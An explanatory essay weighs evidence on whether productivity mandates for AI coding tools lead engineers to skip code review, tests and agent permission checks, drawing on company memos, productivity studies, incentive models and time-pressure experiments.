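# Does pressure for "10X productivity" lead engineers to drop safety checks when they adopt AI tools?

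## What the claim says and what would test it

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. The early ones finished the line a programmer was typing. Today's coding agents plan and carry out programming work themselves, editing files, running commands and trying again when something fails. Adoption has been quick. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google industry survey that put adoption at 90% in 2025. Many company leaders expect the tools to increase output greatly, and "10X", meaning ten times the former output, is the popular shorthand for this.

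The worry is that engineers achieve part of the productivity gain by cutting back on safety. The strongest form of the claim is that leaders who demand 10X productivity cause engineers to drop safety checks, and that this leads to outages, leaks and lost data. A check is any step meant to catch a fault or limit its harm, before or while the software runs.

The claim has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: leaders expect a large gain, engineers feel that expectation as pressure, someone under that pressure cuts a check, and harm follows. Engineers under heavy pressure can keep checking as carefully as before, and checking can decline without any pressure, as in a hobbyist's weekend project. Where a company has both pressure and thin checking, the two may be coincidental or result from some other change. Most evidence shows only one of three things: that pressure was present,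 that checking fell, or, hardest to establish, that the pressure caused the fall.

### How software gets checked

A company keeps its code in shared stores of files called repositories. Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to change how it calculates refunds. She edits a copy of the code, then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can examine before they are merged into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks questions, requests corrections, and approves or rejects it. Review also spreads knowledge, since a second person now understands how refunds work.

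Some of the checking is automated. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check that a customer who returns a 40-euro coat gets 40 euros back. A security scanner searches the code for known kinds of weakness, such as a password left in a file or a web form that lets an outsider reach the customer database. Tests and scanners catch only what somebody thought to look for, which is one reason companies also want a person to read the change.

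Coding agents brought a different kind of check because they can run commands, which can do damage before anyone proposes a change. Most therefore show permission prompts, which require a person's consent before an action such as deleting a folder. Users can switch to auto-approval, which lets the agent act without a prompt each time. A company can also restrict an agent's access so that no command it runs can reach the live customer database.

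Companies often track throughput, the number of pull requests that an engineer or a company produces in a given time. Throughput is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of productivity because a pull request may correct a single comma or take a week of hard thinking.

### Four things that "dropping a check" can mean

An engineer can skip a check outright, for example by merging the refund change without a reviewer or turning on auto-approval for the agent. This is usually clear from the records.

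Engineers can also keep a check but do it less carefully. The colleague might scroll to the bottom of the refund change and click "approve". The company's records would still show a human approval, so researchers look for signs of attention instead. They can distinguish substantive review, where a person writes at least one comment, from silent approval, where a person approves without commenting. This measure is rough, because a reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong and write nothing.

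A third possibility is automated review, in which an AI system reads the pull request instead of a person or alongside one. Whether the company loses anything depends on which problems the system catches and whether anyone still understands the code.

Finally, a company may lack a check for a new AI tool because it never set one up, not because anyone removed it. For example, it may adopt agents without deciding what they may access or change, or who is responsible for their work. Something like this seems common in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that only 19 of 145 repositories with AI-assisted pull requests had any document mentioning AI use, and 15 of those 19 had it in place before the first such pull request arrived. But a missing document is weak evidence of a missing check, because most of the guidance concerned disclosure of AI use, and a project without any guidance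 can still review an agent's pull request like anyone else's.

These outcomes show up in different data, so a study that looks for one can easily miss the others. A count of human approvals, for example, would reveal skipped reviews but not careless ones. The outcomes also need different explanations, because careless reading is an individual's lapse, while management normally decides whether to automate review.

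### What companies have asked for

A "productivity mandate" is any top-down commitment to AI-driven output, from a stated expectation to an enforced numerical target. Most well-known examples require engineers to use AI tools but set no numerical target for their output.

The best-known memo of this kind came from Shopify, the e-commerce company. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent it to staff in late March 2025 and then shared it on X, as Fortune (2025) reported. The memo uses the language of 10X, but not as a target. Lütke praised colleagues who contribute ten times what people once thought possible, wrote that the tools were becoming "10X themselves", and described people using them to get "100X the work done". He required effective use of AI, which he called "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", and added questions about it to performance and peer reviews. The only figure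 he attached to improvement was the company's own growth of 20–40% a year, which staff had to match "just to re-qualify". He also added a rule that could affect workload, requiring teams to show why AI cannot do a job before they ask for more people. The memo does not mention code review, testing or security.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, enforced AI use more strictly. Chief executive Brian Armstrong said on a podcast that he bought licences for two coding assistants and gave every engineer until the end of the week to start using them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*). He called those who had not done so to a Saturday meeting and dismissed the ones without a good reason. He had told engineers that they did not have to use the tools every day yet. He also said that AI wrote about a third of the company's code and that he wanted half by the end of the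 quarter. That target is for the share of code written by AI, not for how much code engineers deliver.

Meta has made AI use part of its performance reviews. In a November 2025 memo, its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation (HR Grapevine, 2025). *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (eWeek, 2026) described the policy as fully active by February 2026. An engineering manager at Meta told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz that managers comparing engineers now see how many tokens each one uses, tokens being the small units of text by which AI companies meter use (*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, 2026). The manager said that high or low use doesn't matter by itself, but that an engineer with little impact and low token use looks like a low performer.

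The evidence for Uber is weaker. Orosz says that Uber, like Meta, tracks token use in performance reviews, but the detail he gives isn't about reviews. He cites an internal analysis in which "power users", who work with agents at least 20 days a month, produced 52% more pull requests than engineers who used AI less. Fortune (2026) reported that a leaderboard ranked Uber's teams by total AI use and that the company's yearly budget for AI coding tools ran out in four months. A leaderboard puts pressure on engineers to use the tools, but it doesn't prove that low use hurts anyone's review.

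Targets for output itself are rarer. In October 2025 Vishal Shah, the executive in charge of Meta's metaverse products, told his staff to "Think 5X, not 5%", according to 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. The software company that He and colleagues studied set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Both goals are well below 10X, which in the published mandates is more a general aspiration than an enforced target.

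The difference between demanding AI use and demanding more output matters to the claim because engineers can meet a demand for use without finishing anything sooner, as some did. An engineer at "the Windows maker" told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that he was inflating his token count, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", so as not to be seen as using too few. His story is good evidence that a metric changed behaviour, but it isn't evidence about safety checks, since wasting tokens takes nothing away from review. Under an output target, however, time spent on checking leaves less time to meet the target.

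Several companies have since eased their push for AI use. Quartz (2026) reported that Duolingo had dropped a policy tying performance evaluations to AI use after staff objected. Uber now caps spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2026). In April 2026 a Meta employee closed an unofficial token leaderboard two days after news of it broke; Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had not asked for this. Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment* reports that in September Meta told engineers it would not judge their impact by token counts or adoption dashboards. A spokesperson said the company had always judged people by their contributions. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese-language account by 龙 of reporting by The Information, adds that managers should weigh the quality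 of output, the speed of work and the difficulty of the problems an engineer takes on. By then, agents already assisted with 93% of Meta's code changes. So pressure to use the tools may be easing where use is nearly universal, but managers still look at speed.

### How large the measured gains are

How much pressure an expectation of 10X would put on engineers depends on how much of that gain the tools provide. He and colleagues summarise randomised trials in which developers with AI completed isolated tasks 21–56% faster. If the top figure means a 56% cut in time, those developers worked about 2.3 times as fast, while a tenfold gain would require a 90% cut.

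Tests on isolated tasks may overstate how much AI tools help, since much of an engineer's effort goes into understanding a large existing codebase. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

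That result is now old, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to replace it, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both intervals include zero (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable, chiefly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those asked said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. METR also lists, as a lesser problem, that some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, including how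 many tests they chose to write. Completion times alone cannot show whether some of the time saved came from writing fewer tests.

Field studies cover far more people but have no random assignment. He and colleagues report that Heilman and colleagues followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers week by week and found roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. Comparing each engineer's weeks with one another removes lasting differences in skill, but a week full of coding could still produce both more AI use and more pull requests.

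In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to match those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. They counted commits, the saved steps that make up a code change. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But most of the increase never reached users. For the later stages, MIT Sloan's summary of the paper gives increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

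Their explanation is that human steps in the chain hold the rest back. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. The number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and a value near zero means hardly at all. A worked example gives a sense of scale. Economists often write output *Y* as a combination of AI's contribution *A* and human effort *H*, and with an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights the formula is

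*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If all three start at 1 and *A* rises to 10 while *H* stays the same, output rises by only about 26%. The equal weights are a simplification for illustration and do not come from the paper. But under other weights too, when people remain essential to part of the work, such as review, a tenfold gain in the rest does not bring a tenfold gain overall.

Some reported gains are larger, and they are worth considering because the tools have improved quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there, assuming a line of code is as valuable as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. Epoch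 AI, a research institute, studied the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours unaided. Despite these uncertainties, output on exceptional days at the companies that build the tools may well be far above anything the trials recorded.

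Engineers' own estimates fall in between. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. The sample was not representative, and developers in METR's early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could review public work from two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that this person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

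The gains measured so far from AI tools are far below 10X, so an engineer whose manager really expected 10X in finished, useful software would have to get most of the increase some other way. The engineer could cut back on checking, but could also work longer hours, choose easier tasks or count output more generously.

### What else could explain less checking

The best test would give all teams the same tools, assign productivity targets to some of them at random, and record which safety checks each team runs before and after. But companies usually impose a target on everyone at the same time, which leaves no comparison group, so researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time.

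The most obvious rival explanation is volume. If agents triple the number of pull requests and the company employs the same reviewers, each change gets less attention even if every reviewer works as hard as ever. Load per reviewer doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. But a mandate may itself have produced the extra volume. In that case the mandate did reduce checking, but by overloading reviewers rather than by making anyone feel pressed to cut corners, and the remedy would be more reviewers. Comparing teams with equal growth in code but unequal pressure would separate the two explanations.

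Engineers may also check less because they have good reason to trust the tools. If an agent's refund code is right more often than a colleague's used to be, it makes sense to read it less closely. If this explanation is correct, faults should stay level or fall as review gets lighter, and engineers should still look hard at risky changes, such as those touching payments. He and colleagues found that the rate of reverts, which are changes that engineers later undo, stayed flat. That is consistent with justified trust, although reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed.

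Habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeated exposure to the same kind of decision, looks similar from the outside but has a different cause. Someone who has approved 200 harmless permission prompts may approve the next one without reading it. People whose trust is justified should start checking more carefully when the tool makes mistakes, whereas habituated people are slow to notice them. Habituation can also occur without an employer, so if people working for themselves stop reading prompts at the same rate as engineers under a mandate, pressure adds little to the explanation.

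Checking may also have been weak all along, since teams approved changes at a glance and shipped code without tests long before AI agents arrived. If a survey showed that half of today's pull requests are approved without comment, we could tell whether checking had declined only by comparing that figure with one from before the tools came in, measured on the same kind of code and with the same definition of a comment. Likewise, an investigator who finds that nobody reviewed the change behind a 2026 outage still has to ask whether that team would have reviewed it in 2020.

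## Why an output target could squeeze out checking

### The arithmetic of a 40-hour week

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and each change takes her eight hours, six for writing and two for checking. The checking includes running tests and reviewing a colleague's change in return for a review of her own. She finishes five changes a week. If an AI tool cuts the writing time to zero and checking takes as long as before, she can finish 20 changes a week. That is four times her former output, and the most she can gain from faster writing alone.

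A 10X target means 50 changes a week, or 48 minutes for each. If she still spends half an hour per change explaining the task to a coding agent and sorting out its output, she has 18 minutes left for checking, down from 120.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

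1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*. Checking takes a quarter of this engineer's time, so her ceiling is 4X. When writing falls from six hours to half an hour, *k* is 12 and the speed-up is 3.2, or 16 changes a week. To reach 10X with her checks intact, she would have to have spent no more than a tenth of her time on them in the first place.

So the size of the target matters a lot. If the tool cuts writing to two hours per change, she can double her output to ten changes a week, at four hours each, and still spend two hours checking each one. But she couldn't reach the 5X that a Meta executive asked of his metaverse staff without cutting checks, even if writing took no time. These hours are invented, and an engineer who spent only 5% of her time on checks could reach at most 20X without cutting them.

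The example also assumes that a change written by AI takes no longer to check than one written by a person, but many programmers disagree. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects comments from practitioners who find that AI code looks polished but is hard to review, because it comes with no design rationale and there is nobody to ask about it. One complains about generating code 10 to 25 times faster without a matching increase in review capacity. If each check took three hours instead of two, the engineer's ceiling would fall from 4X to about 2.7X.

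Whether she gives up checking to reach the target depends partly on what the company rewards.

### When output counts and care does not

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how rewards steer a worker who has several duties. Their examples include teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect their pupils' curiosity, and factory workers on piece rates, who may neglect quality. The same model fits an engineer who has to produce changes and check them:

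- *t*₁ is her effort on producing changes, and *t*₂ is her effort on checking them with care.
- *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the effort costs her, and *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what it is worth to the company.
- *x* = *t*₁ + ε is her measured output, such as a count of pull requests, where ε is random error with variance σ². The company has no measure of *t*₂.
- α*x* + β is her reward, where β is a fixed salary and α is what she gains from each extra unit of measured output.
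- *r* is her aversion to risk.

She chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to make this as large as possible:

α*t*₁ + β − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r*α²σ².

The last term is the burden of an uncertain income, which her effort does not affect. She therefore works on output until the cost to her of slightly more effort, *C*₁, equals α. Checking earns her nothing, so she stops at the point where more of it would start to cost her something. At that point the cost of slightly more checking, *C*₂, is 0. She still does some checking, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point.

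The result then depends on *C*₁₂, which is positive if effort on output makes checking more of a burden, for instance because both use the same hours. If it is positive, each extra unit of output effort lowers her checking effort by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. For example, take the cost function *C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 8*t*₂, where the final term represents her satisfaction from careful work. With α at 7, she puts 4 units of effort into output and 6 into checking. When the company raises α to 10, her total effort rises from 10 units to 12, but she puts 8 into output and only 4 into checking.

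A company that understands this will offer a weaker reward for output. The best α is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the company of slightly more output effort and slightly more checking effort. Suppose there is no measurement error, *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 8. With the cost function above, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If extra checking were worth 20 or more, the company should not reward output at all, even though it could measure output perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse an extreme case in which a worker cares only about total effort and not how it divides between tasks. There, any reward for the measured task drives effort on the other to zero, so where the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is best.

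Some of the assumptions behind these results fail when a company has a mandatory merge gate, a setting that blocks every change until certain checks are complete, such as passing tests and a colleague's approval.

| Assumption in the model | With a mandatory merge gate |
|---|---|
| The company cannot observe checking | Partly fails: the company sees that tests passed and someone approved, but not how closely anyone read the change |
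| The engineer decides how to divide her effort | Partly fails: she cannot skip the check, but a reviewer still decides how much effort to put into it |
| Output and checking compete for the same time | Still holds, unless the company also adds reviewers |
| Engineers do some checking without any reward | Still holds, and close reading now depends on it |
| The reward rises steadily with measured output | Unaffected, though a target is more like a step: it presses hardest on people just short of it |

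A gate therefore rules out the most obvious way of dropping a check, merging without one, but it does little against careless reading. If reviewers have their own output targets and reviews do not count towards them, the model predicts more silent approvals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that some workers do easily measured tasks with strong rewards, while others do hard-to-measure tasks without strong rewards. In software, that could mean having reviewers or testers with no output target. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that the split may not always be possible, since anyone producing output can trade attention to detail for speed.

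The engineer could also meet a target without producing more or checking less. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If she can properly check 16 changes a week, she can split them into 50 small ones and report 10X. This makes the count useless but needn't harm checking, and small changes may be easier to review. Other metrics are riskier. For example, a reviewer can meet a target for review latency, the time that review takes, by approving changes without reading them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews, warns against targets for review latency, lines of code and pull requests because they could create perverse incentives and AI makes them trivial to game.

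### When skipping a check pays

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *p* the chance that it catches a fault nothing else would catch, and *L* the loss the fault would cause. The check is worth doing when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

If an hour of an engineer's time costs €100, a two-hour check costs €200. Suppose a change to the refund code has a 1% chance of containing such a fault, which would cost €100,000. The check prevents an expected loss of €1,000, so it is well worth doing. If the change only rewords a help page and a mistake would cost €500, the same check prevents an expected loss of €5, and she should skip it. At a 1% chance of a fault, the check breaks even when the fault would cost €20,000.

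Under an output target, she has more to consider than wages, because time spent checking is time not spent on the next change. Before AI, she needed six hours to write a change, so two hours of checking reduced the output the company counts by a third of a change. Once writing takes half an hour, the same two hours of checking reduce it by four changes.

The calculation also changes when other people bear part of the loss. If the engineer bears only a share λ of it, through a bad review or a night spent on repairs, she compares λ × *p* × *L* with the cost of the check. In the refund example, if her share is 10%, a €200 check saves her an expected €100, so she skips it. The other 90% of the loss falls on the support team, the rest of the company and customers, who had no say in the decision. She would need to bear at least 20% of the loss for the check to be worth its cost to her.

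Companies face a similar temptation when much of the loss falls on outsiders, as with a leak of customers' card details. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this the central market failure in their theory. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly, so a growing amount of work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Each firm gains by deploying such work unverified and passes part of the risk on to everyone else. MIT Sloan's summary of the theory notes that code people cannot audit often ships anyway. Because the theory covers the whole economy and technology well beyond today's tools, it supports the existence of this incentive better than any claim about how often companies act on it.

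Engineers can also shift the work of checking onto other people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, describes code review as an implicit bargain in which authors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return. An author who submits an agent's work unread saves time but leaves a colleague more to check. If both have output targets, the work may go unchecked.

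The company may not be able to solve this by paying for inspections itself. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) includes a model in which a company pays a fixed cost to inspect the quality of work that someone has produced with AI. The payment lowers the company's profit, but the worker chooses the same AI model and puts in the same effort as before, because the worker pays none of the cost.

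### What changes as AI does more of the work

The break-even rule takes the chance of a fault as given. Several 2026 models also cover how people respond when an AI system does the work and they decide how carefully to check it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Let the AI succeed with probability *a* and the worker with probability *h*. Her stake *S* is what she gains from success plus what she loses from failure, and *K* is the cost to her of doing the task. With checking effort *s*, she detects an AI error with probability φ(*s*) and pays a checking cost *V*(*s*). In this simplified notation, her net gain from checking is

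(1 − *a*)(*Sh* − *K*)φ(*s*) − *V*(*s*).

This is the break-even rule with two additions: she may overlook the fault, and fixing it takes effort and may fail.

The example values in the paper show how a worker's interests can differ from her employer's. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Her stake is 14 and her employer's is 26, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If doing the task herself costs her 3 units, delegating it without checking saves her those 3 units but loses her 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 from the lower success rate, so she gains 1.6. Her choice is rational and doesn't depend on overestimating the AI, but her employer loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and saves only 0.9, leaving it worse off by 1.7.

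Whether a worker checks the AI's output depends on how good she is at spotting its errors, and a small difference in that skill can abruptly change how she works. Workers who are good at it produce better results with AI than without. For those who are not, a better AI system can worsen the results, because they are tempted to delegate work they would have done more reliably themselves.

In an extension of the model that comes close to an output target, Huang and colleagues limit the time available for each task. They find that the limit can make thorough checking impossible, which pushes workers towards delegation or lighter checks. In another extension, the employer rewards checking that it can observe, and more workers check. The model has little evidence behind it, however. Huang and colleagues use 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician to show how real data could supply the model's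 parameters, but they do not present this as a test of the theory. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on 39% of the cases, compared with 45% alone.

Rewarding correct results, rather than checking itself, has a different problem, which is that it gets more expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people who correct an AI system's output and whose pay depends on accuracy. Suppose a reviewer needs €2 to make up for the effort of close reading, which always finds the error if there is one. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, she needs a bonus of at least €20 for each correct result to make close reading worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, she needs €2,000, because she would almost always collect the bonus without reading anything. Yin and colleagues prove that under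 any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, however elaborate, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how often the company plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and a software company would also have to keep the planted ones from reaching customers.

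This work builds on a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary produced with the help of generative AI, they conclude that leaders may rationally delay adopting AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. A company that relies on AI alone has chosen to drop its checks, and it could do so without any output target.

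Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. A firm that pays only for success has to offer at least (10 − 6)/(1 − 0.8) = 20 to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. If AI reduces the effort to 8 for careful work and 2 for passable work, the required pay rises to 30, even though careful work has become easier.

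The firm may then stop asking for care. Suppose success is worth 60 to the firm and the worker could get 3 units elsewhere. Before AI, careful work earns the firm a profit of 40 and passable work 39. With AI, the figures are 30 and 43, so the firm switches to passable work, although careful work would still create more total value (52 against 46). In this model the company, not a harried engineer, decides to accept less care. The result depends on the assumption that AI makes passable work easier by more than it does careful work, and the evidence Fahn and colleagues cite for this comes from writing, customer support and similar tasks. If AI eased careful checking at least as much, the required pay would not rise.

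### Drift without a decision

In all of these models, someone weighs the trade-offs and decides. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explains in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how a workplace can lose its margin of safety without anyone deciding to give it up. He pictures everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance. Crossing the third can cause an accident.

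Managers ask for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid heavy workloads. Both pressures push work towards the limit of what is safe. People vary their methods a little from day to day, keep the variations that save effort or money, and gradually use up the safety margin.

Layers of protection can hide this. Suppose an engineer skims a refund change and an automated test catches the fault. She then has little reason to read the next change more closely. Another team removes a slow test because it trusts reviewers to read the code. Each shortcut is safe only as long as the other layer works, and neither team can see that the other is relying on it. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of a shipping company had tried to save costs at different times without seeing how their decisions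 combined. Sociologists describe a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to regard its departures from the rules as normal.

Under Rasmussen's theory, a productivity mandate should speed up the drift because it adds to the pressure for efficiency. But the pull towards less effort exists in every workplace, so gradual decline fits the theory with or without a mandate. Rasmussen also relied heavily on accident investigations, which provide little evidence about organisations that came under the same pressure and kept their safety margins.

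He was fairly pessimistic about remedies. A safety campaign helps only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra margin they are given. He thought it more promising to show workers where the boundary lies and let them learn to work near it. A software company could, for example, tell each team which faults only human review caught.

### What could keep checking in place

Amdahl's law limits the engineer to 4X only if her checking stays slow. If AI helped her find in 18 minutes the faults that used to take her two hours to find, she could reach 10X without letting more faults through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a similar approach as a common response to the review bottleneck: a second AI model reviews each change before it is merged. Across 810 reviews, the researchers varied how much work the reviewing model did before answering, and measured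 how often it accepted wrong changes and rejected correct ones. Accepting a wrong change lets a fault through, and rejecting a correct one uses up time that the tool was supposed to save.

Automated review also creates some work for people. Participants in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said that verifying an AI reviewer's findings took effort, so the study recommends that engineers put their own code through rounds of AI review before a colleague sees it. Catalini and colleagues worry more fundamentally that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

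Some checks may not be worth keeping. If the company can release the refund change to a few customers first and undo it within minutes, the possible loss might fall from €100,000 to €1,000. The two-hour check then prevents an expected loss of only €10, so dropping it is sensible, whatever prompted it. The same applies if AI makes faults rarer. This reasoning does not cover harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of customer records, where even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million justifies spending €200 on a check.

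Engineers can also work longer. If each change takes half an hour to write and the full two hours to check, 20 changes would fill a 50-hour week. That week would be unpleasant but possible, and it would reach 4X with every check in place. Reaching 10X would mean 50 changes, which would take 125 hours.

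## What experiments on time pressure show

An experiment should be able to show whether engineers who are short of time hand more work to AI and check it less. Researchers can randomly give some people less time than others, keep everything else the same and compare what they do. That rules out most of the other explanations that would be possible in a study of a real company, though only for the hour or so that the experiment lasts. Most of these experiments tested how people use an AI system's advice in tasks far removed from software, but one gave professional developers a programming job and let them use whatever AI tools they liked.

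### Forty developers with one hour or four

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 experienced freelance developers in the United States. Each built one of four small web applications, such as a recipe finder or a work timer. The researchers randomly gave half the developers a one-hour limit and the other half a four-hour limit, and recorded everyone's keystrokes, clicks and screens.

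They wanted to know how much of the work each developer had handed to AI. A language model turned each recording into a list of steps. Another model picked out the steps that involved AI and replaced each one with the steps an average person would have needed to do the same thing by hand. If the real session has *n* steps and the imagined session without AI has *m*, the offloading score is

(*m* − *n*)/*m*,

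which is the share of steps that AI saved.

In one session, a developer accepted a batch of AI suggestions for making an application fit a phone screen. The model replaced that single step with nine manual ones, including finding the right files, editing the layout rules, trying the result at several screen widths and running the tests. If the session had ten steps and the developer did the other nine by hand, it would have taken 18 steps without AI, and the score would be (18 − 10)/18, or about 0.44.

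| Measure | One-hour limit | Four-hour limit | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score (mean) | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Final code traced to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Mental demand, as developers rated it (out of 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| AI output reused directly | 25.6% | 11.9% | descriptive only |
| AI output rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% | descriptive only |

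The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the time limit had no effect. Padmakumar and colleagues report a 43% rise in scores, but the means show a rise of 46%. The mismatch is too small to affect the conclusion, but rounding doesn't explain it.

Developers with a one-hour limit used AI about as often as those with the longer limit (17 AI steps versus 18), but they handed over larger pieces of work. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that each AI step replaced about eight manual steps under the one-hour limit and about five under the longer one.

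It is harder to say whether the developers also checked less. Direct reuse of AI output doubled, but the labelling rules count output as directly reused even if the developer verified it afterwards. The score also counts running the tests in the phone-screen example as work that AI saved, whether the developer ran them later or never did. The researchers did not measure skipped security steps, and the applications ran on the developers' own computers, where mistakes could not harm customers.

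The closest thing to evidence of careless checking comes from a quiz in which each developer answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to do worse, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It reached −0.440 only when the researchers excluded a cluster of about 30% of participants who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. The researchers also interviewed two developers with high offloading scores and poor recall. In some cases, they had not known that a feature was in their application, or had asked for a "typical" version of something and never verified what they got.

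Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, from earlier research, that time pressure makes people rely on AI more, and used that assumption to test whether their new score worked. This limits what the experiment can prove about time pressure itself. When older measures failed to separate the two groups, the researchers concluded that those measures were less sensitive. A reader who doubts the assumption could just as well conclude that the short limit had a modest effect. The correlation between time limit and score was 0.37, so the limit accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. The two groups also found the work about equally demanding.

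### When a code change is marked urgent

Managers can also pressure people by calling the work urgent. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tested this on code review with 37 students, most of them at master's or doctoral level. Each student reviewed six fixes for real bugs in an open-source charting program, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers varied only the labels, which marked a fix as high or low priority and credited it to a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

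Reviewers spent longer on high-priority fixes than on the others, 449 seconds on average against 406 (*p* = 0.04), and their eyes rested on the material for longer too. If urgency had made them careless, they should have spent less time. They accepted 56% of the high-priority fixes and 50% of the others, and judged 70% and 63% correctly, but both differences could easily be due to chance. They looked more at the relevant tests when a fix was labeled high priority, and more at the relevant code when it was not. They also rated high-priority fixes as better overall, although the researchers had controlled for quality.

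About two thirds of the students said that urgency did not influence whether they accepted a fix, and the acceptance rates are consistent with that. Yabesi and colleagues note that earlier studies of real projects found higher acceptance for high-priority changes. The supposed seniority of the fix's author had no detectable effect on time, accuracy or acceptance, though it shifted where people looked.

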